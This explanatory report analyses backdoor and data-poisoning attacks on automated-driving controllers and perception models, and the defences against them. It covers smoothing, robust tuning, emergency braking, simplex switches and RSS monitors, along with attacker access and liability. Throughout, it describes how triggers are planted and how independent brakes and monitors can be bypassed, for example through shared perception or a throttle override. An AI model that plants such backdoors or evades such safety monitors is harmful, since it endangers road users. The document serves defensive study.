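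The trigger in this test had speeds of 3.8 and 2.2 m/s, a gap of 1.9 metres and a malicious acceleration of 0.42 m/s². Suppose the backdoor responds to gaps within 0.3 metres of 1.9 metres, and the errors in the gap have a standard deviation of 0.76 metres. About 31% of the noisy copies activate the backdoor. If the rest command braking at 3 m/s², the average command is to brake at 1.95 m/s², well above the 0.67 m/s² needed to avoid contact. But if the backdoor responds to gaps within 1 metre of the trigger's, 81% of the copies activate it, the average command is to brake at only 0.22 m/s², and the car crashes.

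More noise weakens the backdoor but also makes the controller's normal responses less precise. Wang and colleagues chose the noise by maximising a ratio. The numerator is the average traffic speed divided by the spread of speeds, which is high when traffic flows fast and evenly. The denominator measures how differently the network's hidden layer responds to trigger samples and clean samples. The best standard deviations were 10% of the measurement for the two speeds and 40% for the distance. Using the same percentage for all three gave worse results.

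With this noise, the controller still cleared the traffic jam, and its accelerations on trigger samples fell sharply. Wang and colleagues conclude that smoothing neutralised every trigger sample. However, the controller must brake to prevent the crash, so accelerating less is not enough. The researchers do not report in how many simulated attacks the smoothed controller avoided a crash.

The method also needs examples of the trigger. Wang and colleagues generated them with the procedure they had used to design the attack, which gave the defence an advantage a manufacturer wouldn't have. Noise chosen for one guessed trigger might be too weak for a wider trigger or one at motorway speeds.

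### Training that weakens the poison

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act during training. The first smooths the recorded driving commands by averaging each with its neighbours. When the backdoor made the car brake suddenly, smoothing cut the failure rate from 100% to 21% on the easiest map, 24% on the middle one (close to the 23% for a clean agent) and 31% on the hardest. When the backdoor made the car turn left, the failure rate stayed at 100% on all three maps. The researchers suggest that a turn combines steering and speed in a way that simple smoothing can't undo.

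The second defence limits how much any one record can change the network and adds random noise to each update. It had no effect on the failure rate for either action, because the poisoned records did not cause unusually large updates.

Training methods meant to produce safer drivers did little better. One trained agents only on recorded drives with few safety violations, but the poisoned drives also had few violations, so they passed the filter. Its agents failed in 71% to 92% of triggered runs. A more cautious method reduced this to between 65% and 73%, but with no attack, its agent earned about a quarter less reward on the easiest map.

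### Limiting the gain of a cruise controller

For PID and LQR controllers, engineers can attack the problem at its source by preventing a high peak in the gain. Burbano and colleagues first tried regularisation, which penalises large values during tuning. For a PID controller, the procedure minimises:

$$\text{tuning error} + \lambda\,(K_p^2 + K_i^2 + K_d^2)$$

A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the three gains small. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak they reached.

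| Poisoned controller | Peak gain without regularisation | Peak gain with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB (factor 1.46) | 0.93 dB (1.11) |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB (5.2) | 14.31 dB (5.2) |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB (2.5) | 3.67 dB (1.53) |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB (1.87) | 0 dB (1) |

The PID cruise controller improved so much that its peak fell below the 1.25 dB measured for an untampered 2015 electric car at its shortest following setting. But the penalty can't grow without limit, because all three gains approach zero as λ increases, and a controller with zero gains doesn't respond to the car ahead. Burbano and colleagues report the peaks but not how well the regularised controllers kept their distance.

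Regularisation failed on the LQR cruise controller because the penalty applies to intermediate quantities, not to the final gains. Even with an extremely large penalty, the procedure produces the best controller for the car the record describes. If the record is false, that controller can still have a sharp peak on the real car.

The researchers therefore designed a second defence for LQR, called robust optimisation. It assumes from the start that someone may have altered the record:

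$$\min_K L(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G_K \rVert_\infty \le \gamma \ \text{ for every } \Delta \text{ with } \lVert \Delta \rVert_{\max} \le \varepsilon$$

K is the set of gains, and L measures performance on the record as received. Δ is the possible tampering, ε is the largest change to any single value, and γ is the highest peak gain the engineers will accept. If each value may be wrong by up to ε, many different cars could have produced the true record, and K must keep the peak gain below γ for all of them.

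That gives infinitely many conditions to check. The matrix S-lemma, a theorem from control theory, turns them into a single matrix inequality that standard software can solve. In simulation, the resulting cruise controller responded almost like one tuned on clean data even when its data had been poisoned, and the attacker could not make the car crash.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker changed no value by more than ε, and the engineers have to guess that limit. In a lane-keeping test, changes of up to 0.04% of the largest recorded value, made to a tenth of the data, gave a peak of only 1.03 dB. Changes of up to 0.1% gave 7.96 dB. A design that allowed for only the smaller changes would have no guarantee against the larger ones. Engineers can choose a larger ε, but the gains must then suit a wider range of possible cars, which may make the controller worse at following. If ε is too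 large, there may be no gains that satisfy the condition.

The guarantee also assumes that the car behaves roughly linearly around its normal operating point. It limits only amplification, so a car whose controller has a peak gain below γ can still hit the vehicle ahead if the gap is short and that vehicle brakes hard enough.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes two ways an attacker who controls the training can build them.

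The first backdoor works with any model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that prove who sent a message. The backdoored model misbehaves only when its input contains a valid signature. If nobody can forge the signature, someone who can run the model but not read its code provably can't find even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete network and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the model, then trains it normally on clean data. The proof covers certain simple models built from random features, but not deep networks trained by reinforcement learning, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. The four researchers also showed how to make a backdoor persist when the buyer trains the model further, so fine-tuning won't remove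 every backdoor.

The signature method wouldn't work on the ring-road controller because its three 16-bit measurements provide only 48 bits, while a common type of signature takes 512. No driver could reproduce a signature through speeds and distances either. A camera image is large enough to contain one, so the result is more relevant to perception and end-to-end systems. Even there, the attacker would have to get the exact pattern through a real camera on a moving car.

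A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, showed that engineers can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method depends on a known regularity in the correct answers. Suppose the right acceleration is a linear function f of the speeds and the gap. Then for any shift r:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x+r) + f(x-r)\big)$$

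The car can give the suspect controller two randomly shifted states on opposite sides of the real traffic state x, instead of x itself, and average the two commands. It repeats this with other random shifts and takes the median of the averages. If each shifted state has a 5% chance of activating the backdoor, each pair has at most a 10% chance of activating it. With 15 independent pairs, the chance that a majority activate it is at most about 1 in 30,000.

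This resembles input smoothing but requires knowledge of good driving rather than examples of the trigger. The 2024 proofs cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to another function with a suitable mathematical structure. Ordinary car following is roughly linear over small changes in speed and gap. It is not linear close to a collision, because the braking needed grows with the square of the closing speed. The insurance attack takes place in those conditions.

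## Brakes and monitors that do not trust the controller

A manufacturer that never finds a backdoor can still fit the car with a second system that brakes when the controller drives the car towards a collision. This system must measure the gap and the closing speed, and its command to brake must override the controller's command to accelerate. It needs no information about the trigger, the poisoned data or the network. Burbano and colleagues sort defences against backdoors into changes to training, methods that find or repair a bad model, and filters that reject inputs containing a trigger. An independent brake fits none of these groups because it responds to the danger, whatever the cause.

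The cars in the simulated ring-road and cruise-control crashes had no such brake, but the published speeds and gaps are enough to estimate what one would have done.

### What emergency braking would do

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) estimates the time to collision from radar, cameras or both. As that time falls, a typical system warns the driver and then brakes. Designers delay the braking until a crash is imminent because unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous, especially with another car close behind.

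The table assumes that AEB commands full braking when the time to collision falls to one second, and that the brakes then take 0.3 seconds to reach 8 m/s². Real systems differ. The table covers the ring-road crash and two invented examples from earlier sections. In one, the follower is travelling at 72 km/h and accelerating, 15 metres behind a braking car. In the other, it is on a motorway, 30 metres behind a car travelling at constant speed.

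| Case | Latest moment for full braking to prevent contact | Closing speed at impact without AEB | With AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 0.9 s after the trigger | 9 km/h | No impact |
| 72 km/h | 1.7 s | 44 km/h | 23 km/h |
| Motorway | 3.8 s | 48 km/h | 15 km/h |

In the two faster cases, this system starts slightly too late and only makes the crash less severe. If it acted at 1.5 seconds to collision instead of 1 second, it would prevent both crashes.

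AEB would probably have prevented the simulated cruise-control crash as well. The cars were closing at 5.4 m/s at contact. If the middle car was braking at 2.5 m/s², full braking by the car behind would have removed that closing speed in about a second, while the gap shrank by less than 3 metres.

### How well current systems brake

Nearly all new American cars have AEB because of a voluntary pledge that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and NHTSA negotiated with 20 carmakers in 2016. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system meets the pledge's modest standard if it slows the car by 16 km/h in either of two tests, run at 19 and 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both. A system that could slow the car by only 16 km/h would reduce the motorway impact from 48 to 32 km/h.

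Many systems do much better. The current IIHS test uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, at speeds of 50, 60 and 70 km/h. More than 70% of the 85 2025 models it evaluated earned an acceptable or good rating, and IIHS reports that more than 77% of the 2026 models tested by the time of its awards did so.

Most of the vehicles rated poor in IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* slowed too little at 60 km/h to go on to further braking tests, even with an ordinary car straight ahead. They usually warned the driver in time, but in a backdoored car a warning helps only if somebody is ready to act on it.

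Traffic from the side is harder for AEB than a lead vehicle. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, 2026) describes tests of four 2026 cars at intersections by the motoring organisation AAA. The cars' brakes prevented collisions in the standardised scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. An attacker who knew this might prefer a backdoor that steers or pulls out into crossing traffic.

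### The American and UN rules

US carmakers do not yet have to meet a federal performance standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA issued one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024, and most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a lead vehicle at speeds up to 100 km/h and must brake automatically when a collision is imminent at speeds up to 145 km/h. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

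One of the standard's tests closely resembles the 72 km/h example. The lead vehicle brakes at 3 to 5 m/s² from 50 or 80 km/h, with the test car 12 to 40 metres behind. But the test car approaches at a steady speed, so a pass doesn't show that AEB would overcome a controller that keeps commanding throttle.

Carmakers petitioned against the rule, and NHTSA made small changes in response in November 2024. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists clearer requirements for warning signals and a correction to one pedestrian test. The industry's trade group went to court over the rule in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, and it was still on hold when Harris and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

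On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles at the same time. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

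The UN counterpart, Regulation 152, already applies to new cars in the European Union and several other markets, but it covers lower speeds. AEB must work at least between 10 and 60 km/h, and in good conditions it must avoid a stationary car at up to 40 km/h. The ring-road car, at 14 km/h, falls inside that range, and the motorway car falls outside it.

Regulators are still revising the UN rule. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a January 2026 proposal to adapt Regulation 152 and ten others to automated driving systems. It also shows that a working group was discussing the rule's collision-warning requirements in June, with further meetings planned for September and November.

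### A simple controller that can take over

AEB acts only when a crash is close. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, can intervene earlier. It pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and adds a switch between them. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a backup that uses the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

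The switch works from a set of recoverable states, R, from which the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if } x' \in R \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle, and x′ is the state the complex controller's command would lead to. If x′ is recoverable, the switch passes that command to the vehicle. Otherwise, it discards the command.

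In the ring-road crash, with the lead vehicle at constant speed, a simple controller that only brakes at 4 m/s² could have prevented contact if it had taken over within 0.73 seconds of the trigger. The switch only has to calculate where the backdoored command would take the vehicle, without classifying the command as malicious.

A simple backup controller can still contain a backdoor. Engineers often use a linear controller with a few fixed gains as the backup, and Burbano and colleagues put backdoors in controllers of that kind. If engineers tune the main controller and the backup from the same poisoned record, both may be faulty. A fixed instruction to brake has no tuned gains for an attacker to corrupt.

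Designers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the gap is safe, a lead vehicle that repeats the trigger can activate the backdoor again. Keeping the backup in control until the car has stopped somewhere safe avoids this. The car should also record each takeover, because several close together in easy traffic would be good evidence that something is wrong with the complex controller.

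### A minimum distance that anyone can calculate

The switch needs a boundary, and responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) provides one for car following. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They imagine a bad moment. The lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the follower accelerates for a short response time and only then brakes. The gap must be long enough to prevent contact even so:

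$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The symbols are:

- $d_{\min}$, the smallest safe gap
- $v_r$, the speed of the follower (the rear vehicle)
- $v_f$, the speed of the lead vehicle (the front one)
- $\rho$, the follower's response time
- $a_{\max}$, the most the follower could accelerate during the response time
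- $b_{\min}$, the braking that the follower will at least achieve afterwards
- $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking expected of the lead vehicle
- $[\;]_+$, which replaces a negative result with zero

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers during the response time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the lead vehicle's braking distance.

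The rule suits this problem because it already assumes that the follower accelerates at the worst moment. The formula holds whether a slow reaction or a backdoor causes the acceleration, provided that the acceleration stays below $a_{\max}$ and the monitor can end it within the response time.

This example assumes that the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration limit is 2 m/s², the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the lead vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the single-lane crash that Wang and colleagues published, the follower was travelling at 3.99 m/s and the lead vehicle at 2.23 m/s. The smallest safe gap was therefore 2.00 + 0.25 + 3.11 − 0.31 = 5.05 metres, but the actual gap was 2.17 metres. The table repeats the calculation for steady traffic and the other published triggers, with speeds in m/s and distances in metres.

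| Situation | Follower's speed | Lead vehicle's speed | Smallest safe gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic on the ring | 3.80 | 3.80 | 4.1 | About 5 |
| Insurance attack, one lane | 3.99 | 2.23 | 5.05 | 2.17 |
| Insurance attack, two lanes | 3.80 | 1.81 | 4.8 | 2.08 |
| Insurance attack, penalty on large weights | 3.38 | 2.20 | 4.0 | 2.78 |
| Congestion attack | 3.99 | 3.64 | 4.5 | 13.45 |

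A monitor with these settings would not intervene in steady traffic, but it would have done so before each of the three crashes. In the single-lane run, if the lead vehicle had been travelling at 2.23 m/s throughout the approach, the gap would have fallen below the limit about 1.6 seconds before the trigger. If the lead vehicle slowed only at the last moment, the cars had already been closer than the 4.4 metres the rule requires when both travel at 3.99 m/s. In either case, the monitor would have started braking before the traffic reached the trigger, and the backdoor might never have activated.

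Even a monitor that detected nothing until the trigger would have had a good chance of preventing the crash. If the controller had accelerated for the full half second and the monitor had then braked at 4 m/s², the cars would have missed each other by about 0.6 metres. If the monitor had braked without that delay and the lead vehicle had kept a constant speed, about 0.7 m/s² would have been enough.

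The attacker chooses to keep the speed constant, though. Li and colleagues also assume that the lead vehicle holds its speed for the last second, and at these speeds they treat a gap as dangerous only below about 2.3 metres. RSS more than doubles that distance because the lead vehicle may brake hard. If it had braked hard at the trigger, a monitor that waited for the 2.3-metre gap would have acted too late.

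RSS would not stop the congestion attack. The gap of 13.45 metres is far longer than the rule requires, and the rule doesn't prohibit unnecessary braking.

The result also depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the response time were one second instead of half a second, the smallest safe gap in steady ring traffic would be 8.1 metres. The ring has no room for gaps that large, so the monitor would brake constantly and bring back the jams.

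At 72 km/h, the original settings require a gap of 40 metres, but the cruise controllers in the simulated attack were set to follow at 15 or 20 metres. If engineers assume that the follower can brake as hard as the lead vehicle, at 8 m/s², the required gap drops to 13 metres. That would permit the distances used in the attack, but the assumption would be false on a wet road. A carmaker that wants short following distances has a commercial reason to choose optimistic values.

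### How the protection fails

A separate brake gives little protection if it relies on the same perception as the controller. Some backdoors hide a road user from the detector, and if AEB takes its list of objects from that detector, it won't brake for that road user. RSS has the same weakness because it can't check the distance to a vehicle that isn't on the list.

Suppose a triggered detector misses the lead vehicle 90% of the time, and a separate radar with its own software misses it 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, both miss it in 4.5% of cases. If the brake relies on the triggered detector instead of the radar, it misses the vehicle in 90% of cases. A second sensor does not help if its measurements pass through the poisoned network before they reach the brake.

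A brake can also be installed but switched off. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and lost the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the designers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to avoid false alarms.

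Uber had arranged for Volvo's AEB to be inactive whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its AEB switched on, under 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The crash involved a pedestrian rather than a vehicle ahead, and no backdoor, but in the simulations an independent brake usually prevented the collision when the driving software failed to brake. Uber afterwards kept Volvo's system active during automated driving.

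Drivers can turn AEB off too. A proposed change to Regulation 152, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would require at least two deliberate actions by the driver in cars where switching off stability control also disables AEB.

In some designs, the throttle can cancel emergency braking. AEB must let a driver overrule a false alarm, and Regulation 152 allows a clear action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor, to interrupt the braking. This is safe if the system reads the pedal's position. If it reads a combined throttle signal that also carries the controller's commands, a backdoored controller could cancel the braking too. The ring-road attack's gentle acceleration of 0.78 m/s² would probably not count as an override, but full throttle might. If nothing cancels the brakes, they are strong enough to slow the car even while the controller accelerates, since 8 m/s² of braking against 3 m/s²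 of acceleration leaves a deceleration of about 5 m/s².

Designers sometimes make a system ignore certain objects, as Ford did with stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed. An attacker could choose a trigger that appears only in such a scene, where the backup is weakest.

Unintended blind spots offer the same opportunity. Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* reports that the AEB in six current cars tested by the German motoring club ADAC had trouble with pedestrians who wore reflective clothing in the dark. According to IIHS, some systems still struggle with motorcycles at higher speeds. If the lead vehicle were a motorcycle, automatic braking would be weaker and the rider would have almost no protection.

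### The driver as the last resort

If both the controller and the brake fail, a supervising driver may still stop the car. Researchers measure how quickly drivers respond by signalling them to take over from an automated car, in a simulator or on a test track, and timing their first steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, with averages for individual test conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

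Takeover times are longer when the situation isn't urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to resume control with no emergency ahead. Drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and up to 29 seconds when busy with another task.

A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to start full braking is too late in two of the three crashes in the first table of this section. Full braking has to start within 0.9 seconds on the ring road and 1.7 seconds in the 72 km/h example. The motorway example allows 3.8 seconds, about one second more than the driver needs.

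Even that comparison understates the time a driver would need, because most of the studies measure from when an alarm sounds, and a backdoored controller gives no alarm. The driver first has to notice that the car is accelerating when it should not, and may wait a moment for it to correct itself. AEB's collision warning could serve as the alarm, but it comes late. On the ring road, the time to collision was already down to 1.2 seconds at the trigger.

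The slower cruise-control attack gives the driver more time to react, but only if the driver is watching. The operator in the Uber car had been looking at a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so its last protection is an independent brake, if the company has fitted one and left it switched on.

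## Who could plant a backdoor, and who answers for the crash

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished model before the car is in use. Studies of these attacks assume different kinds of access, and only some of these assumptions fit how companies now build driving software.

### How much access each attack needs

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the genuine training data, retrains the finished controller and hands it to the user. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a customer designs the network and supplies the data, but lacks the skill or computers to train it and pays another company to do so. That company can poison the data, change the rewards and control the rest of the training.

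A large robotaxi company would be unlikely to outsource its training like this. A carmaker that buys a finished driver-assistance system is closer to this situation, because the supplier has done the training and may not share the data. A single employee of the supplier could then plant the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues assume a contractor who labels the data and can alter it, but doesn't control the training or know which algorithm the developer will use. Outside labelling is normal in the industry. They point out that the labelling company Scale AI worked on two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, and that a third, BDD100K, relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online for pay. But labellers mostly mark objects in recordings, and this attack also changes the recorded driving commands and the rewards. The commands come from the car's logs, so a developer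 who kept the originals could compare them with what the contractor sent back.

In the world-model attack by Shuai and colleagues, the attacker can only add poisoned video to a developer's fine-tuning data. They note that developers often adapt such models from outside recordings and openly published versions. Supplying enough poisoned video would be difficult, though, because five per cent of the 28,130 training windows is about 1,400, and each needs a convincing rider edited into it. A company that sells driving video could supply that many, but someone who contributes a few clips could not.

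Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could break into a test fleet's data loggers, or corrupt an outside supplier or shared repository of tuning records. Both routes are plausible. But if engineers record data from several cars of the same model, the altered record may disagree with the others.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model and publish it. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads an open vision-language model, has a commercial AI agent edit its weights, and uploads the result to a public site, perhaps under a name that people could mistake for the original. The attacker needs no access to the victim's company. The paper's two applications are content moderation and reading text from images, so it is unclear whether such edits would work on a driving model.

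| Study | What the attacker has to control | Match with current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Data and retraining | Reasonable for a system bought from a supplier, poor for a company that trains its own |
| Chen and colleagues | The recorded dataset | Partial, since labellers rarely handle driving commands |
| Shuai and colleagues | A small share of the fine-tuning video | Good where developers buy or share video |
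| Burbano and colleagues | Tuning records | Good, but requires a break-in or a corrupt supplier |
| *TrojanMaxxing* | A published model | Good for open models, but not tested on driving |

### Open driving models

The last route became more relevant to cars in 2026. In January, NVIDIA (2026) launched Alpamayo, a family of open driving models, and named the carmakers JLR and Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber among its potential users. The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, which have been public since 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. The licence lets companies fine-tune the model, build on it and sell the result. NVIDIA reports more than 500,000 downloads of the Alpamayo family.

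NVIDIA intends the largest model mainly for data centres, where it can train a smaller model to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. The smaller model then runs in the car. A backdoor might not survive distillation, because a small model trained only on ordinary scenes may never encounter the trigger. But NVIDIA also offers the large model as a tool for labelling a company's own driving recordings. A tampered copy could write false labels for any recording that contained the trigger, and those labels would become training data.

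Nothing suggests that Alpamayo itself contains a backdoor. A manufacturer can avoid altered copies by downloading the model from NVIDIA's own page and checking that the files match the published originals. These steps do not protect against an insider who changes the model before its release.

### What the VillainNet experiments tested

In January 2026 Georgia Tech announced a backdoor called VillainNet in a press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. According to the release, an attacker could take control of a self-driving taxi when it rains, hold the passengers hostage and threaten to crash. The attack would be "nearly guaranteed to work" and could affect any automated vehicle that runs on AI.

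*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, is much narrower. It studies supernets, large networks that contain a huge number of overlapping smaller ones. A device can switch between these subnetworks as conditions change. A car might use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm, when it drives slowly, and a faster one in sunshine. The researchers found a way to confine a backdoor almost entirely to one chosen subnetwork, even though the subnetworks all share weights.

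They tested it on two collections of small images, one of German traffic signs and one of everyday objects. The trigger was a coloured square in the image. Rain could make the car select the poisoned subnetwork, but the backdoor would cause a misreading only if the image also contained the square. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded on the chosen subnetwork in 89% of cases on average for one network design and 96% for the other. The experiments involved no cars, real or simulated, so they did not test whether the attack could control a taxi or make it hit a vehicle ahead.

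The press release also calls detection infeasible because it would take 66 times more computing. That figure is the average number of subnetworks a tester must sample at random to find a poisoned one. In the hardest case, 4 of 1,000 sampled subnetworks revealed the backdoor, so a tester would need about 750 samples for a 95% chance of finding it. That takes a lot of computing but is hardly impossible, given that the researchers ran their whole evaluation in about 100 hours on modest university equipment. A manufacturer could also restrict its cars to a dozen subnetworks and test each one.

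The access that Oygenblik and colleagues assume is broadly realistic. Training a supernet can take more than a thousand hours of processor time, so organisations share finished ones, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with them. An insider or malicious software on the training servers could also plant the backdoor. The attacker still has to work out how the car chooses among its subnetworks, and the researchers acknowledge a gap between their tests and a real attack.

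### Would anybody bother?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoored driving controller in a production vehicle. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known poisoning incidents in the press or in earlier research, and the later backdoor studies described here report only experiments. The lack of reported cases is limited evidence that none has occurred, because investigators could easily mistake a triggered crash for a software fault or a driver's error.

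The closest confirmed case is Volkswagen's emissions software, which was meant to pass tests, not to cause crashes. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Around 11 million cars contained the software by the time US regulators exposed it in 2015. Volkswagen used it deliberately, so it was not an attack on the company, but the case shows that software which behaves well in tests and differently on the road can remain in millions of cars for years.

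Sceptics have a strong case against the insurance attack. A fraudster who wants a rear-end collision can brake hard in front of a human driver, which takes no technical skill or access to anyone's data. The payments are also small. In England and Wales, fixed compensation for whiplash ranges from £275 for an injury lasting up to three months to just under £5,000 for one lasting up to two years. Ten collisions with two claimants each would bring in at most £100,000 for those injuries, and would put the claimants' names into databases that insurers search for this pattern.

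Someone who wants to do harm also has easier options. An employee who can alter training data may be able to alter the car's ordinary software, and an outsider may not need to touch the training. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car and changed the picture on it to influence an automated car following behind. In simulation, they led the following car to a destination they chose on 34 of 39 routes. The method works best with a copy of the target's model or a similar one, which open models make easier to get. Two of the researchers had also worked on *BADControl*.

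A backdoor still has advantages for someone with other aims. A large screen is easy to notice, and hard braking shows up on a dashboard camera. The lead vehicle in the ring-road attack only had to slow down a little, so a recording of the crash would make the automated car look entirely at fault. The person who plants the backdoor does not have to be near the crash and may have left the company years before.

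A backdoor is also reusable. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, any opponent who knows of a planted flaw can exploit it. One person could therefore plant a backdoor and sell knowledge of it to others. But each buyer makes a leak more likely, and a manufacturer that learns the trigger can test for it directly.

Extortion could pay far more than insurance claims, because a recall of half a million cars would cost a carmaker much more than one whiplash claim costs an insurer. The extortionist would have to prove that the backdoor exists, probably by demonstrating it, which would help engineers find it. A government that wanted to disrupt another country's traffic or kill a particular passenger could instead keep the backdoor secret until using it. Sun and colleagues name similar targets for their attack, including cash transports and politically sensitive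 vehicles.

Some attackers will spend years preparing a backdoor. In 2024 an engineer discovered one in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. The attacker, using a false name, had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project to gain its maintainer's trust. An attack on a shared driving dataset or model might look much the same. On balance, a well-funded group could credibly build a backdoor for sabotage, but money from staged crashes is a poor reason to build one.

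### Why the rear driver usually gets the blame

After a rear-end collision, courts generally start by assuming that the driver behind was following too closely or not paying attention. Many US states make this a rebuttable presumption, so the rear driver is at fault unless the evidence shows otherwise. German courts apply a similar rule of experience. English law has no formal presumption, but under the Highway Code drivers should leave enough room to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows, and courts usually hold the rear driver responsible.

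The rear driver can rebut the presumption by showing that the lead vehicle reversed, cut in and immediately braked, stopped for no reason, or had broken brake lights. The front driver may then bear some or all of the blame. In *Birge v. Charron* (2012), the Supreme Court of Florida held that evidence of the front driver's negligence can overcome the presumption.

Criminals already exploit this starting point in a fraud that British insurers call "crash for cash". In its simplest form, a driver brakes sharply for no reason, sometimes with the brake lights disconnected, and then claims for repairs, a hire car and neck injuries. In the American "swoop and squat", one car cuts in front of another, which brakes too suddenly for the victim behind it to stop. The first car drives away, and the driver of the second blames it for the braking. Extra passengers often join the claim, including some who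 were never in the car.

The larger schemes target commercial vehicles because they carry more insurance. In New Orleans, federal prosecutors charged more than 60 people over staged collisions with heavy lorries. In some collisions, a driver known as a "slammer" hit the lorry on purpose and then left, and a passenger pretended to have been the driver. One of the accused, Cornelius Garrison, was cooperating with investigators when a gunman killed him in 2020.

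Robotaxis would be attractive targets for fraud in one respect, because every claim would be against a large company. But their cameras record the other car before, during and after the crash, which makes it hard to invent passengers or explain away sudden braking. A backdoor would remove the need for sudden braking, so insurers would have to rely on their other main clue, the same people or addresses appearing in claim after claim.

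### Who is liable when software is driving

With ordinary cruise control, the person at the wheel remains the driver. If the controller in *BADControl* caused a crash on a British road, the driver's insurer would pay the victims, and the police might investigate the driver for careless driving. The driver or insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but would have to show that the car was defective.

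American juries can divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. In August 2025, a Miami jury decided a case in which a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

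In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay anyone injured in a crash that the car causes while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

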